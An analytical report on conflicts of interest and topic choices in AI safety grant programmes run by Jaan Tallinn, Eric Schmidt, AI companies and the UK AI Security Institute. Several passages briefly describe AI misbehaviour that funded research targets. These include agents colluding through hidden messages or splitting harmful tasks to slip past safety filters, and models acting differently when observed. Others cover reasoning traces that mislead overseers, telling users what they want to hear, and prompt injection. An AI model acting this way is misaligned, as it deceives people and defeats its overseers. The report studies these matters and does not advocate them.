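Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has made a subtler version of this argument. She said Tallinn appoints others to decide on grants because he has a conflict of interest, but they may favour the industry more than they realise. She thinks this is true of most of the established AI safety community. On this view, grants could favour the industry without Tallinn interfering. Many safety researchers have friends at Anthropic, have worked for AI companies or hope to, and may find a technical project more respectable than a protest outside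 an office.

Another participant in the same discussion compared this to newsrooms where reporters learn what their editors dislike and stop proposing it. Nobody orders them to stop, and they may not notice they are doing it. This kind of bias would be very hard to find in the fund's records, because the applications it hurt would look like ordinary rejections.

One reply disputed Elmore's premise, saying that Tallinn generally did not vote on the fund's grants but that his reasons for delegating probably had little to do with conflicts of interest. This defends his motives but weakens the case for delegation as a safeguard. If he delegates to save time, or because he thinks several people judge better than one, there is no reason to expect the system to have the features a conflict policy would need. For example, the 2025 announcement lists recommenders but does not disclose whether any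 of them own shares in AI companies. By contrast, Open Philanthropy published its staff's ties to applicants for the much smaller grant programme it supported in 2015.

The choice of recommenders only partly supports Elmore's objection. Solaiman works for an AI company, and three of the twelve are anonymous, so outsiders can't check their connections. But Soares and Bourgon want frontier development to stop, and Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic in public. The 2024 recommenders included the blogger Scott Alexander, who had mocked how close AI companies and AI safety groups are by imagining oil firms and environmentalists as one happy "fossil fuel community". Someone who wanted a panel comfortable with the industry would probably have picked other people.

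Elmore's objection is more convincing about methods than about opinions. The 2025 list has many researchers, policy institutes and training programmes, but few groups that try to mobilise the public. One enthusiastic recommender can be enough to win a grant, so a protest group that applied and got nothing must have excited none of the twelve, or only someone to whom Tallinn gave little weight. The recommenders may have had good reasons, such as a belief that protests achieve little or make legislators less willing to listen. Elmore suspects that even sincere judgements like these are skewed, and the grant list is not enough to determine whether they are.

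### What delegation protects against

Delegation works best against the most blatant conflict of interest, in which a donor rejects an application because it threatens the value of his shares. Tallinn would have to override publicly named recommenders to do this in the S-process, and some of them might object. The fund lets recommenders share their own inputs, so a large unexplained cut to a grant could become public.

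Delegation offers much less protection against Tallinn's influence over the system as a whole. He helps pick the speculators, sets priorities, decides how far to trust each recommender and can adjust the result. Musk had fewer of these powers over his 2015 grants, although Tallinn's process discloses more about who recommended what.

Some of the remaining gaps would be easy to close. SFF could publish Tallinn's curves and every change he made after the simulation, and ask recommenders to disclose their AI shares. It could also let someone with no tie to Tallinn choose a few of the speculators, so that an unwelcome applicant had another way to be considered. These changes would not remove a bias that the whole field shares, so a group such as PauseAI would still need donors who do not think like the field's usual funders.

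The gaps will matter more if Tallinn begins to sell his shares and give away the proceeds. Donating 5% of an $18 billion stake each year would come to $900 million, about 26 times the 2025 round. A testing group can now replace his money with someone else's, but at that scale nearly every large grant in its field might depend on how much he trusted a dozen people.

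## Safety funds shared with AI developers

Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt also give to pooled funds, which are grant programmes with several donors. Pooling prevents any one shareholder from choosing all the projects. But in three recent cases the other donors include AI companies, which have a more direct interest in the results than their shareholders do.

| Programme | Total | AI companies that pay | Investor-donors who pay | Who runs it |
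|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund (2023) | $12 million | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Schmidt, Tallinn | A nonprofit until 2025, then the companies' own forum |
| Alignment Project (2025) | £27 million | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | Schmidt | A British government institute |
| Multi-agent safety call (2026) | Up to $10 million | Google DeepMind, with support from Google's charitable arm | Schmidt | Its four partners |

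### How the AI Safety Fund began

In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced more than $10 million for outside research on AI safety through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded that year. *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* lists Schmidt, Tallinn, and the McGovern and Packard foundations as the other donors. The forum gave only a total, so it is unclear how much came from the companies.

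The fund was mainly meant to pay for new tests of dangerous capabilities and better red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something harmful. Earlier that year, the forum's members had promised at the White House to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems, and the forum called the fund an important part of keeping that promise. Schmidt and Tallinn were therefore helping to pay for something the companies had already promised to do.

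The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, ran the fund. A committee of independent experts, company experts and experienced grant-makers advised it. The companies had a formal advisory role from the start, but their employees did not manage the money.

Meridian invited the first grantees instead of holding an open competition, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Twelve recipients shared $4 million. One of them, SecureBio, built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about problems in laboratory work on viruses. SecureBio and its collaborators reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model answered about 44% correctly, against about 22% for expert virologists. The result was awkward for OpenAI, one of the fund's founders, so company money evidently did not stop grantees from publishing unfavorable findings.

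The fund paid only for research on models that companies had already deployed, so it could not support tests before release, when a bad result might still delay the launch. The condition may have been practical, since Meridian had no unreleased models to offer, but four of the fund's donors had them and could have given some grantees access.

### What the second round asked for

Meridian held an open competition for the second round, with three calls for proposals in late 2024. The AI Safety Fund's biosecurity *RFP* (2024) requested tests of whether models could help someone obtain dangerous pathogens, solve problems in the laboratory or avoid detection. It also invited work on removing hazardous knowledge from models. The AI Safety Fund's cybersecurity *RFP* (2024) requested tests of whether models could find and exploit new software flaws, as well as uplift studies, which compare how well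 people do a task with and without AI. The AI Safety Fund's agent evaluation *RFP* (2024) covered AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and ways to identify AI-generated media.

All three calls included an assurance that the fund was independent of its donors and that criticizing them would not disqualify a proposal. This protected applicants who disliked the companies. But every call was for technical research, so an investigation into whether OpenAI or Anthropic had kept its safety promises would probably not have qualified.

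More than 100 teams applied, and 11 won grants totalling more than $5.2 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* gives the project titles but not the amount of each grant. The classification below is based on those titles, so some judgements are uncertain.

| Grantee | Subject | Risk | Dangerous-capability evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm | Probably biological, given SecureBio's field | Yes |
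| Faculty AI | Automated red teaming | Biological | Yes |
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for experiments designed with AI | Biological | Probably |
| California Institute of Technology | Detecting proteins that mimic biological threats | Biological | No, a detection tool |
| University of Illinois | Agents that can operate a computer | Cyberattacks | Yes |
| Nemesys Insights | A benchmark and uplift study, apparently on industrial control systems | Cyberattacks | Yes |
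| Morgan State University | People's cybersecurity work with and without AI | Cyberattacks | Probably |
| Apollo Research | Monitors that detect scheming by agents | Acting beyond human control | No, a safeguard |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of agents | Groups of agents | No |
| University of Toronto | How sanctions regulate groups of language models | Groups of agents | No |
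| FAR AI | The "safety-adversary gap" in language models | General misuse | Unclear |

About six of the 11 projects evaluate dangerous capabilities, or seven if FAR AI's project counts. Seven projects concern biological threats or cyberattacks. None of the project titles is about AI-generated media, although the forum lists "synthetic content" among the risks the round addresses.

SecureBio and Nemesys had also won grants in the first round. SecureBio and FAR AI also received money through Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, so he supports both through two channels.

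### Schmidt's support for FutureHouse

FutureHouse is a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco that builds AI systems to automate scientific research. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google CEO Schmidt Bets AI Will Shake Up Scientific Research* (2023) reported that Eric Schmidt was funding it. FutureHouse has described itself as "primarily funded by Eric Schmidt", and on another page credits him and Wendy Schmidt with making its first two years possible. It launched in September 2023, so those years include January 2025, when applications to the AI Safety Fund closed.

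A donor to the fund was therefore also the main backer of one of its applicants. Nothing suggests that Schmidt influenced the award, and FutureHouse has also won support from Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation. The fund required applicants to satisfy a conflict-of-interest policy, but when the forum announced the grants, it listed Schmidt Sciences as a donor and FutureHouse as a grantee without mentioning the connection.

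FutureHouse's products create a second conflict of interest. It builds AI that can plan experiments, and the fund is paying it to develop benchmarks for AI-driven experimental design. Few groups know more about the subject, but FutureHouse has a reason to favor benchmarks that its own systems would pass.

### The companies' forum takes over

Meridian announced in June 2025 that it would close, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund. According to the forum's *Our mission*, member companies finance the forum through fees, and their representatives make up its board. The forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one board member each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of them work in policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy.

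The AI Safety Fund presented the forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage. It can be one, because a test is more useful if developers are willing and able to run it. But months earlier, the fund had advertised its independence from its donors. Four of those donors now have employees on the board of the organisation that manages the fund.

The change's effect on the second round is unclear. Applications closed about five months before Meridian announced its closure, so Meridian may have done much of the reviewing. The forum made the awards in November 2025 and said only that the review had been rigorous, without naming the reviewers.

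The two rounds used about $9.2 million of the $12 million, which leaves about $2.8 million, less running costs. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* says the rest will go to "narrowly-scoped" projects on urgent bottlenecks in safety research. The Forum, whose members are AI companies, will presumably decide which bottlenecks are urgent.

The forum has been more careful in deciding whether to publish a separate study, which it is paying for with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio. The study tests whether AI helps novices complete a laboratory procedure by giving one group an AI model and the other only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* explains that a review by an independent board of biosafety and national security experts will determine whether and when the results are published. Some findings about biological weapons are too dangerous to publish, but a company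 could also use that danger as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result. An independent board makes this harder, and the forum could use a similar one to choose the fund's remaining grants.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, runs the Alignment Project, the largest of the three programmes. The project funds research on how to make AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control. It began in July 2025 with £15 million. Its first backers included Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and two British public research funders.

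OpenAI, Microsoft and several smaller backers joined the fund in early 2026 and brought the total to £27 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, nearly half of the new money and about a fifth of the total. The institute did not say how much Anthropic or Schmidt Sciences gave.

The UK AI Security Institute published the research agenda, *Our priority research areas*. The agenda's two goals are to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, and to design systems that do not try. The institute has its own alignment team, so it would probably have asked much the same questions without company money. However, an AI developer could be comfortable with both goals, since neither is about whether companies should build such systems at all.

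More than 800 teams from 42 countries applied. They first submitted a short expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem they wanted to solve. Reviewers assessed relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101 applicants. The institute then gave each one a research sponsor, who was to spend four weeks helping to improve the proposal. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full applications, and 60 projects won grants.

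About 59% of shortlisted teams succeeded, compared with at most 7.5% of all applicants. Most applicants were rejected at the first stage, when reviewers had the least to read on each one. The published timetable allowed one week for this stage, although the institute may have taken longer once it saw how many people had applied.

The companies could take part in the second stage. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* states that each funder may "review and score applications according to their own criteria". Anthropic could therefore have given a low score to a project that threatened its business, and so could Schmidt Sciences. The guidance does not explain how much these scores count. One funder's low score need not have led to an application's rejection, since another of the many backers could still have paid for it. Publishing the scores, or at least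 each funder's criteria, would show whether the companies' preferences differed from those of the public funders.

The institute describes three of the winning projects in detail. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how rules and incentives could constrain AI systems, including by controlling what they remember. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing "Scientist AI", in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, so that it is less likely to deceive people or pursue hidden goals.

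The grant to LawZero is some evidence against bias toward the corporate funders. Anthropic and OpenAI sell agents that act with growing independence, and Bengio's approach is partly an alternative to them. But the project might also help its corporate funders if it produces a trustworthy system for checking their agents, which could make those agents safer to sell.

The UK government promised a second round of awards in the summer of 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The UK AI Security Institute has since said that it is unlikely to run a similar programme that year. The institute's *The Alignment Project* puts the awards from the first round at more than £27 million, so that round appears to have used all the money.

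### Overlapping roles on the advisory board

An advisory board guides the Alignment Project's strategy. Schmidt Sciences (2025) listed four members at the launch: Bengio, Zico Kolter, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln. Two of them had other ties to the project's funders or grantees.

| Adviser | Tie to a funder | Tie to a grantee |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter | OpenAI board member; Schmidt Sciences grantee | None known |
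| Yoshua Bengio | Schmidt Sciences has supported his research | Founder of LawZero |

Kolter's position became more awkward after the launch. OpenAI was not yet a backer when the project named him as an adviser, but it later made the largest publicly known contribution. He has a duty to OpenAI as a director, but as an adviser he helps to steer research that could show that the company's safety methods do not work. He also receives money from Schmidt Sciences, another of the project's funders. When Schmidt Sciences quoted him in its announcement, it identified him as an adviser and its own grantee but did not mention OpenAI.

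Bengio advised a programme that then gave money to LawZero, an organisation he had founded. In its account of the awards, the institute identified him as LawZero's founder but did not mention that he was also an adviser. The advisory board's stated job was to guide strategy, and other people reviewed the applications, so he may have played no part in awarding the grant. The institute has not said whether he stayed out of discussions that affected LawZero.

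Neither case shows that anyone acted improperly, and the project benefits from having two of the field's most accomplished researchers on its board. But readers should not have to compare several press releases to find these connections. A short public list of advisers' roles and the decisions they stayed out of would be enough to disclose them.

### The 2026 multi-agent call

In June 2026 Google DeepMind and Schmidt Sciences offered up to $10 million for research on how large numbers of AI agents behave together. Their partners were the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supported the funding call. Researchers could apply for up to $300,000 or up to $1 million, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind,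 and ARIA*.

The concern is that agents that are safe individually may be dangerous in groups. For example, several agents might divide a harmful task into harmless-looking parts so that no agent's safety filter is triggered. Agents might also collude through hidden messages, or one failure might set off many others. Developers mostly test models one at a time, so they would miss these problems.

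The full agenda, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, credits three papers as its inspiration:

- Google DeepMind's "Distributional AGI Safety" considers how very capable AI could emerge from a network of more limited systems.
- ARIA's "Scaling Trust" argues that agents need secure ways to make agreements without an intermediary.
- The Cooperative AI Foundation's "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" describes failures that arise only when agents interact.

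All three papers therefore came from organisations behind the call, and Schmidt Sciences is the only one of the four partners without a paper on the list. The agenda also cites work by many outside researchers, some of it from as far back as the 1980s. The field is young, and its funders have written some of its main papers, so leaving those out would have been odd. But researchers who think these papers focus on the wrong problems may find it harder to get money.

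The funders' interests are easier to see in the part on agent infrastructure, the shared systems that let agents identify and deal with one another. The call describes replacing "increasingly entrenched incumbents" as less tractable and asks applicants to test and strengthen existing systems instead. Its example is A2A, a communication standard that Google introduced in 2025 and later handed to the Linux Foundation. The call criticises such standards for putting usefulness ahead of security, but a team that wanted to build a rival to A2A would still have been a poor fit, which benefits Google.

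The call lists "agentic inequality and power concentration" as out of scope, treating unequal access to powerful agents as a separate research agenda. The distinction is reasonable, but Google is one of the companies most likely to gain from such inequality, and Schmidt owns shares in several others. The call also excludes purely philosophical or policy research.

Other exclusions go against the funders' commercial interests. The call excludes product development and work that mainly makes agents more capable, even if it is presented as safety research. It also excludes solutions that depend on one party controlling all the agents, an arrangement a dominant company might like. Overall, the list looks like an attempt to keep a technical programme focused, though one exclusion also happens to suit the funders.

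Applications closed in early August. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) said the partners expected to announce the awards in autumn 2026, but did not say who would choose the recipients. The partners do not appear to have announced any awards by early December.

### What the companies contribute

Computing power is the clearest practical benefit of involving companies. The Alignment Project can give researchers cloud computing from Amazon and credits for using AI models over the internet. Many university teams could not otherwise afford large experiments. The multi-agent call excludes studies of simple "toy" systems. Researchers are expected to work with agents built on frontier models, which can be expensive to run in large numbers. Some of the call's grant money will presumably return to AI developers as usage fees.

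Access to models is a much weaker benefit than it appears. The AI Safety Fund covers only deployed models, and credits usually buy the same access that any paying customer has. None of the three programmes offers grantees access to a model before its release. Only developers can provide early access, so it would be a more valuable contribution than cash, which a foundation or government could supply.

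The companies have also made the programmes larger. The Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million at the exchange rate implied by its launch figures) is slightly more than Tallinn's fund recommended in its 2025 round. OpenAI's contribution alone would pay for about 12 average-sized grants. Without it, the institute would probably have turned down some good proposals.

### How much say the companies get

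Companies have the most control over the AI Safety Fund, because they chose its main focus and their forum now manages it. Tallinn's own fund, which does not depend on company money, also supports some of the same testing groups. Testing groups received about a tenth of his 2025 round, while dangerous-capability evaluations make up about half of the AI Safety Fund's second cohort. This difference may reflect the companies' preferences, or only the AI Safety Fund's narrower purpose.

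Rivalry between the companies gives some protection. Google, for example, would object if Anthropic tried to design a test that only Google's models would fail. But rivalry does not help when all the companies want the same thing. They may all prefer research on how to make powerful AI safe to research on whether they should slow down, keep their promises more faithfully or pay for the harm they cause. The three programmes leave little or no room for the second kind of research.

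Pooling also does less to limit an investor-donor's influence if the other donors have the same interests. Schmidt owns part of Anthropic, and both he and Anthropic pay into the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project, so a finding that hurt Anthropic's sales would cost them both money. The British and Canadian public bodies in the Alignment Project have no such shares, which makes them a better safeguard than more companies and shareholders would be.

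## What Schmidt Sciences' safety grants include and exclude

Schmidt Sciences contributes to the pooled funds alongside other donors, but it also runs its own safety programme. Its staff write the research agenda and judge the proposals with outside reviewers. The programme began as SAFE-AI, became AI Safety Science in 2025 and is now called Science of Trustworthy AI. It published a list of out-of-scope topics for each of its three rounds, so outsiders can check which topics the staff ruled out, which of those they funded anyway, and when they changed their minds.

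### The 2024 draft agenda

The first of these documents is Schmidt Sciences' *SAFE-AI* (2024), a draft agenda from September of that year. It opens with the complaint that many safety benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for scoring AI models) had no clear scientific basis and that new models were quickly surpassing them. The staff wanted principles for building tests that would apply to many models and stay useful as the technology changed.

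Most of the staff's questions were about whether a test result means what it appears to mean. A model's training data may have included the test questions, so that a high score reflects memorization. A finding about a small model may not hold for a large one. If one language model grades another, the grader may be biased or easy to fool. They also asked how to build closed environments where researchers can let an agent do almost anything without harming anyone.

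In a passage that was mildly awkward for Anthropic, the draft says developers decide "only by intuition" how capable a model must be before it needs stronger precautions, and it cites Anthropic's safety policy as an example.

The agenda also had an applied part, where the commercial motive is fairly easy to see. Schmidt Sciences planned to fund tests of weaknesses that are "currently a barrier" to the wider use of language models in industries such as education and healthcare. Its examples included inaccuracy, hate speech, deception, misreading what a user wants, and leaks of private information. Both an investor who wanted more customers for AI and a hospital that wanted to protect its patients would choose much the same list.

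The staff gave reasons for four of their five exclusions.

| Excluded in September 2024 | Stated reason |
|---|---|
| Red teaming, by people or by software | Useful engineering, but not basic science |
| Ethics, policy and governance | "Hugely important", but a matter for separate grants from Schmidt Sciences and others |
| Conventional formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a specification) | Doubtful for the largest models, and the British funder ARIA already planned to pay for it |
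| New methods for making models safer | Some would come out of the funded research anyway, and fixes would matter more later in the programme |
| Catastrophic risk, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that spread copies of themselves | None |

The lack of a stated reason matters because the last row covers most of what dangerous-capability evaluations test. However, the staff called the whole list provisional and promised to revisit it.

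### The first 27 projects

Five months later, Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced 27 awards averaging about $370,000. OpenAI provided access to its models, and the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit directed by Schmidt's co-author Dan Hendrycks, provided computing power. The announcement does not explain how the staff found or chose the winners.

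Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists the project titles. The grouping below is based only on those titles, and several projects could fit in more than one row.

| What the projects examine | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Whether test results are trustworthy | 9 | Leaked test questions, models that grade other models, a toolkit for building benchmarks |
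| Groups of interacting agents | 5 | Privacy leaks between agents, safety as a problem in game theory |
| How agents behave at work | 4 | "Five Nines of Reliability for AI Agents", agents that write software |
| Deliberate attacks on models and agents | 3 | Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads |
| Harmful abilities or behaviour | 3 | Cyberattacks, deception and misinformation |
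| Other methods | 3 | A guardrail for frontier models, moral decision-making, formal verification of software |

The largest group closely follows the draft's main theme, but the titles reflect the applied part of the draft much less. None of the 27 mentions education or healthcare, and the only industry named is software engineering. If the programme had been meant to remove particular obstacles for particular customers, at least a few titles would probably show it, though a study of reliability could still help someone sell agents to hospitals.

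### Where the awards departed from the draft

Two of the departures from the draft were at the University of Illinois. *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* (Adams, 2025) reports that Daniel Kang would measure how well AI agents carry out complex cyberattacks. The draft had named cybersecurity capabilities among the catastrophic risks it excluded. Bo Li would build a virtual environment with advanced red-teaming algorithms, although the draft had excluded automated red teaming. Li also planned to study how much access to a model different kinds of evaluation require, which is important to outside testers because they depend on companies for access.

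The grants also include work on safety methods. Six of the 27 titles mention a guardrail, a defence, or a way to mitigate or eliminate a problem. The formal verification project is a less certain exception, because its title refers to verifying software, while the staff's doubts were about verifying large language models.

Both Illinois projects produce tests, which may be why they won funding. The staff seem to have cared more about whether a proposal advanced the science of testing than whether its subject was on the excluded list. However, they funded little work on catastrophic risk, and no title mentions biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or models that copy themselves.

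### The 2025 call on reasoning models

The next round, in March 2025, was narrower. Schmidt Sciences asked for research on inference-time compute, the computing a model uses while it works out an answer. Developers had recently found that models did much better on hard problems if they first wrote out a long chain of intermediate steps. This raised a new safety question about whether the written steps show how the model really reached its answer. If they do, an overseer can read them and catch a dangerous plan, but otherwise they falsely reassure the overseer.

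Under the terms in Schmidt Sciences' *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025), applicants first described a problem and an approach in up to 500 words, and staff then invited some of them to write full proposals. Projects could last 12 to 18 months and cost up to $500,000. The programme's page now lists twenty projects on inference-time compute. One of them seems to be Aylin Caliskan's study of whether language models reason towards conclusions they already favour. Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) reports a $300,000 grant for the study.

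Five of the 20 titles concern whether people can rely on a model's written reasoning, including "Will Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Significantly Improve Safety?" Another project looks for Hawthorne effects, the tendency of people to behave differently when they know someone is observing them. A model with that tendency could pass its safety tests and misbehave afterwards. Evidence of either problem would probably reflect poorly on the developers.

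Schmidt Sciences' staff had already relaxed the list of out-of-scope topics. They now invited methods for making models safer and allowed all red teaming except manual red teaming. Research on catastrophic risk was eligible if it concerned inference-time compute. Policy and regulation remained excluded.

### The 2026 agenda

Schmidt Sciences' 2026 agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, focuses far more on the risks from the models themselves. It compares frontier AI development to alchemy, since developers add data and computing power and hope that good behaviour will emerge. Its central subject is misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what people intended. For example, developers may want a model to be helpful but reward it whenever users approve of its answers. Users usually approve of helpful answers during training, but later a user may approve of a false answer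 because it is what they wanted to hear.

The agenda has three aims: to explain and forecast misalignment, to develop measurements and remedies that still work in unfamiliar conditions, and to find ways for people to oversee AI systems that surpass them, as well as large groups of interacting systems. One idea for overseeing a superhuman system is to have two models debate a question in front of a weaker judge, in the hope that spotting a flaw is easier than finding the answer. The staff note that most work of this kind has been theoretical, and they want experiments that show when such methods fail.

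The possible grants are also much bigger. Schmidt Sciences offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in the other, so a single grant could equal half the first round's total or more. It said it was most interested in ambitious proposals for the upper tier.

### Construct and predictive validity

The 2026 agenda calls for evaluations with construct validity and predictive validity, which psychologists have long demanded of their tests. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure, and predictive validity if its scores predict what happens outside the test.

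Suppose a shop wants an AI agent to handle refunds, and a benchmark has 100 typical requests. Agents A and B each complete 80 of them. Agent A succeeds on the same 80 requests every time and fails on the other 20. Agent B has an independent 80% chance of success on any request. If each agent attempts every request five times, A gets 80 of them right all five times. B can expect to manage that with only

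100 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 33 requests.

Both agents score 80% on the benchmark. That is a fair measure of average success but not of reliability, because the two agents are not equally reliable. The shop could also learn which requests A fails on and send those to its staff, whereas B could fail on any request.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of real benchmarks. It proposes measuring whether an agent behaves consistently from run to run, copes with small changes in its task, fails in predictable ways and avoids severe errors. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* applies twelve such metrics to 15 agents on two benchmarks, and reports that recent gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. In AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, the researchers explain why 99% accuracy is not enough for an agent working alone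 in a high-stakes setting. They think it needs between 99.9% and 99.999%, or at most one failure in 1,000 to 100,000 attempts, before unpredictable errors stop being a concern.

SecureBio's virology test, which the AI Safety Fund paid for, scores models on questions about laboratory problems. The scores would have predictive validity if novices who used a high-scoring model did better in a real laboratory than novices who used a low-scoring one. If they didn't, perhaps because the hard part is manual skill, the test would exaggerate the danger. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* describes a University of Virginia project, led by Stephen Turner, that will compare benchmark scores with real-world laboratory capabilities.

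The agenda also requires that a test stay informative when developers train their models to pass it. Schmidt Sciences warned applicants that proposals for new benchmarks were unlikely to succeed without a credible argument that the benchmarks were valid.

More valid tests could help or hurt an AI company. A model that failed a cruder test might pass a more valid one, or a reassuring score might turn out to be meaningless. Nobody knows which will happen more often, so a donor's interest in valid tests reveals little about their motives.

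### How the exclusions changed

| Topic | 2024 draft | 2025 call on reasoning | 2026 agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Excluded | Excluded if unrelated to inference-time compute | Excludes direct tests that need a security clearance or dangerous materials |
| Red teaming | Excluded | Excluded if people do it | Excluded if unconnected to the basic science of robustness |
| New safety methods | Excluded | Invited | Invited, except safeguards such as filters on a model's inputs and outputs |
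| Formal verification | Excluded, with one exception | Excluded if unrelated to inference-time compute | Not on the list |
| Policy and governance | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Fairness, accountability and bias | Ethics excluded | Not on the list | Excluded unless tied to the agenda's questions |
| Interpretability alone | Not on the list | Not on the list | Excluded, because it has its own pilot programme |

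The 2026 list also rules out generic capability tests with no clear link to safety, near-term product engineering, and content authentication, such as watermarks for AI-generated images.

Schmidt Sciences' exclusion of some dangerous-capability tests is ambiguous. It covers "direct" tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities, or of a model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own, "which require security clearance or direct access to dangerous materials". The more natural reading is that this excludes only tests that need such clearance or access, but it could also exclude all these tests, with the final clause explaining why. Under the narrower reading, SecureBio's 322 questions would probably qualify for funding, and so would most tests of whether a model can copy itself to another computer, since these involve no pathogens or explosives.

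Other parts of the agenda support the narrower reading. The staff asked how a model's autonomy and the help it gives users grow with its size, and whether several agents together could have a dangerous ability that none has alone. In 2024 the programme refused to fund work on catastrophic risk, but it now funds research on much of it.

### How the staff choose

Proposals for the 2026 call were due on 17 May. Schmidt Sciences told applicants that its staff and external reviewers would judge each one as a whole, considering its fit with the agenda, scientific quality, potential impact, feasibility, team and cost. They would favour collaborations between several laboratories and, for the larger grants, give priority to projects that were a main focus of the lead researcher's work.

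Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) allows universities and nonprofits to lead projects, but lets companies such as Anthropic join only as partners. It limits overheads to 10% of the award.

Schmidt Sciences funds multi-year projects through a series of one-year gifts. Later gifts are not guaranteed and depend on how well the team is meeting the goals it set for itself. This is convenient for both sides, but it also gives the funder a yearly chance to drop research it has come to dislike, even though the stated test is progress. A gift also comes with a simple letter, while a grant agreement usually has terms on matters such as intellectual property. Researchers would be better protected if Schmidt Sciences committed the full sum at the start, as it is willing to do for particular posts where hiring rules require it.

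Eric Schmidt praised the programme when it announced the first awards, but neither the call nor the FAQ gives him a role in selecting projects. They also do not identify the external reviewers or the final decision-maker. By contrast, Jaan Tallinn's fund names most of its recommenders and describes his powers in some detail.

Schmidt Sciences (2026) announced in September that it may use AI tools to help evaluate proposals, because it receives thousands a year across all its programmes. It promised to protect confidential material but did not name the tools. If it used Claude, which is made by a company that Schmidt partly owns, the model would be helping to judge proposals for testing models like itself. Applicants could check whether this was happening if Schmidt Sciences named the tools.

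Schmidt Sciences promised decisions on its 2026 call by the summer. On 18 September the programme's page still listed only the 27 original projects and the 20 on inference-time compute, so the new agenda cannot yet be compared with the awards made under it.

### A British public funder's choices

The UK AI Security Institute, which runs the Alignment Project, also made separate grants for research on how AI affects society and its infrastructure. The winners it lists include a Leeds team studying how AI agents cooperate in telecommunications and how that cooperation is governed. Another project examines the privacy risks of models that can work out where someone took a photograph. Yali Du of King's College London is evaluating how groups of agents cooperate.

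Du's project would have fitted easily into the Schmidt programme, which funded five projects on groups of agents. The photograph project might have fitted too. The Leeds project would have been harder to fit because part of it concerned governance, which Schmidt Sciences has excluded every time. The British institute wanted its grants to inform governance.

The two funders have similar aims on adoption, though. The institute hopes the research will help make AI's "integration into critical infrastructure" safe and beneficial, much as the 2024 draft aimed to remove the weaknesses that kept AI out of hospitals and schools. The institute has no AI shares to protect, so a wish to see AI used more widely is weak evidence that a funder is thinking about its investments. The institute is a useful comparison but not a neutral one, because a government hoping for economic growth has its own reasons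 to want adoption.

This is only one public funder, and it designed these grants to cover society as well as technology. A purely technical public programme might have had exclusions much closer to Schmidt's.

### Why these topics and not others?

Schmidt's interest in selling AI explains the applied part of the 2024 draft well, and may explain why the programme's descriptions mention reliability and "trustworthy deployment" so often. But it explains the later agendas poorly. Someone trying to sell AI to nervous customers would be unlikely to publicise research on models that deceive their users. The 2026 list also excludes filters that block harmful requests and answers, which are among the first things those customers would ask for.

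In 2024 Schmidt Sciences' staff excluded catastrophic risk from its safety grants. An investor who hoped to burden smaller rivals with expensive tests would have made that risk a priority. However, Schmidt Sciences was paying for such tests through the AI Safety Fund.

That points to a division of labour among funders, which better explains several of the exclusions. In late 2024 the AI Safety Fund was calling for proposals on biological threats, cyberattacks and AI agents, almost the same subjects that Schmidt Sciences had just excluded from its programme. ARIA was covering formal verification, and Schmidt Sciences later started a separate pilot for interpretability. The draft gave this kind of reason for two of its exclusions but not for catastrophic risk, so this explanation for excluding catastrophic risk is still a guess.

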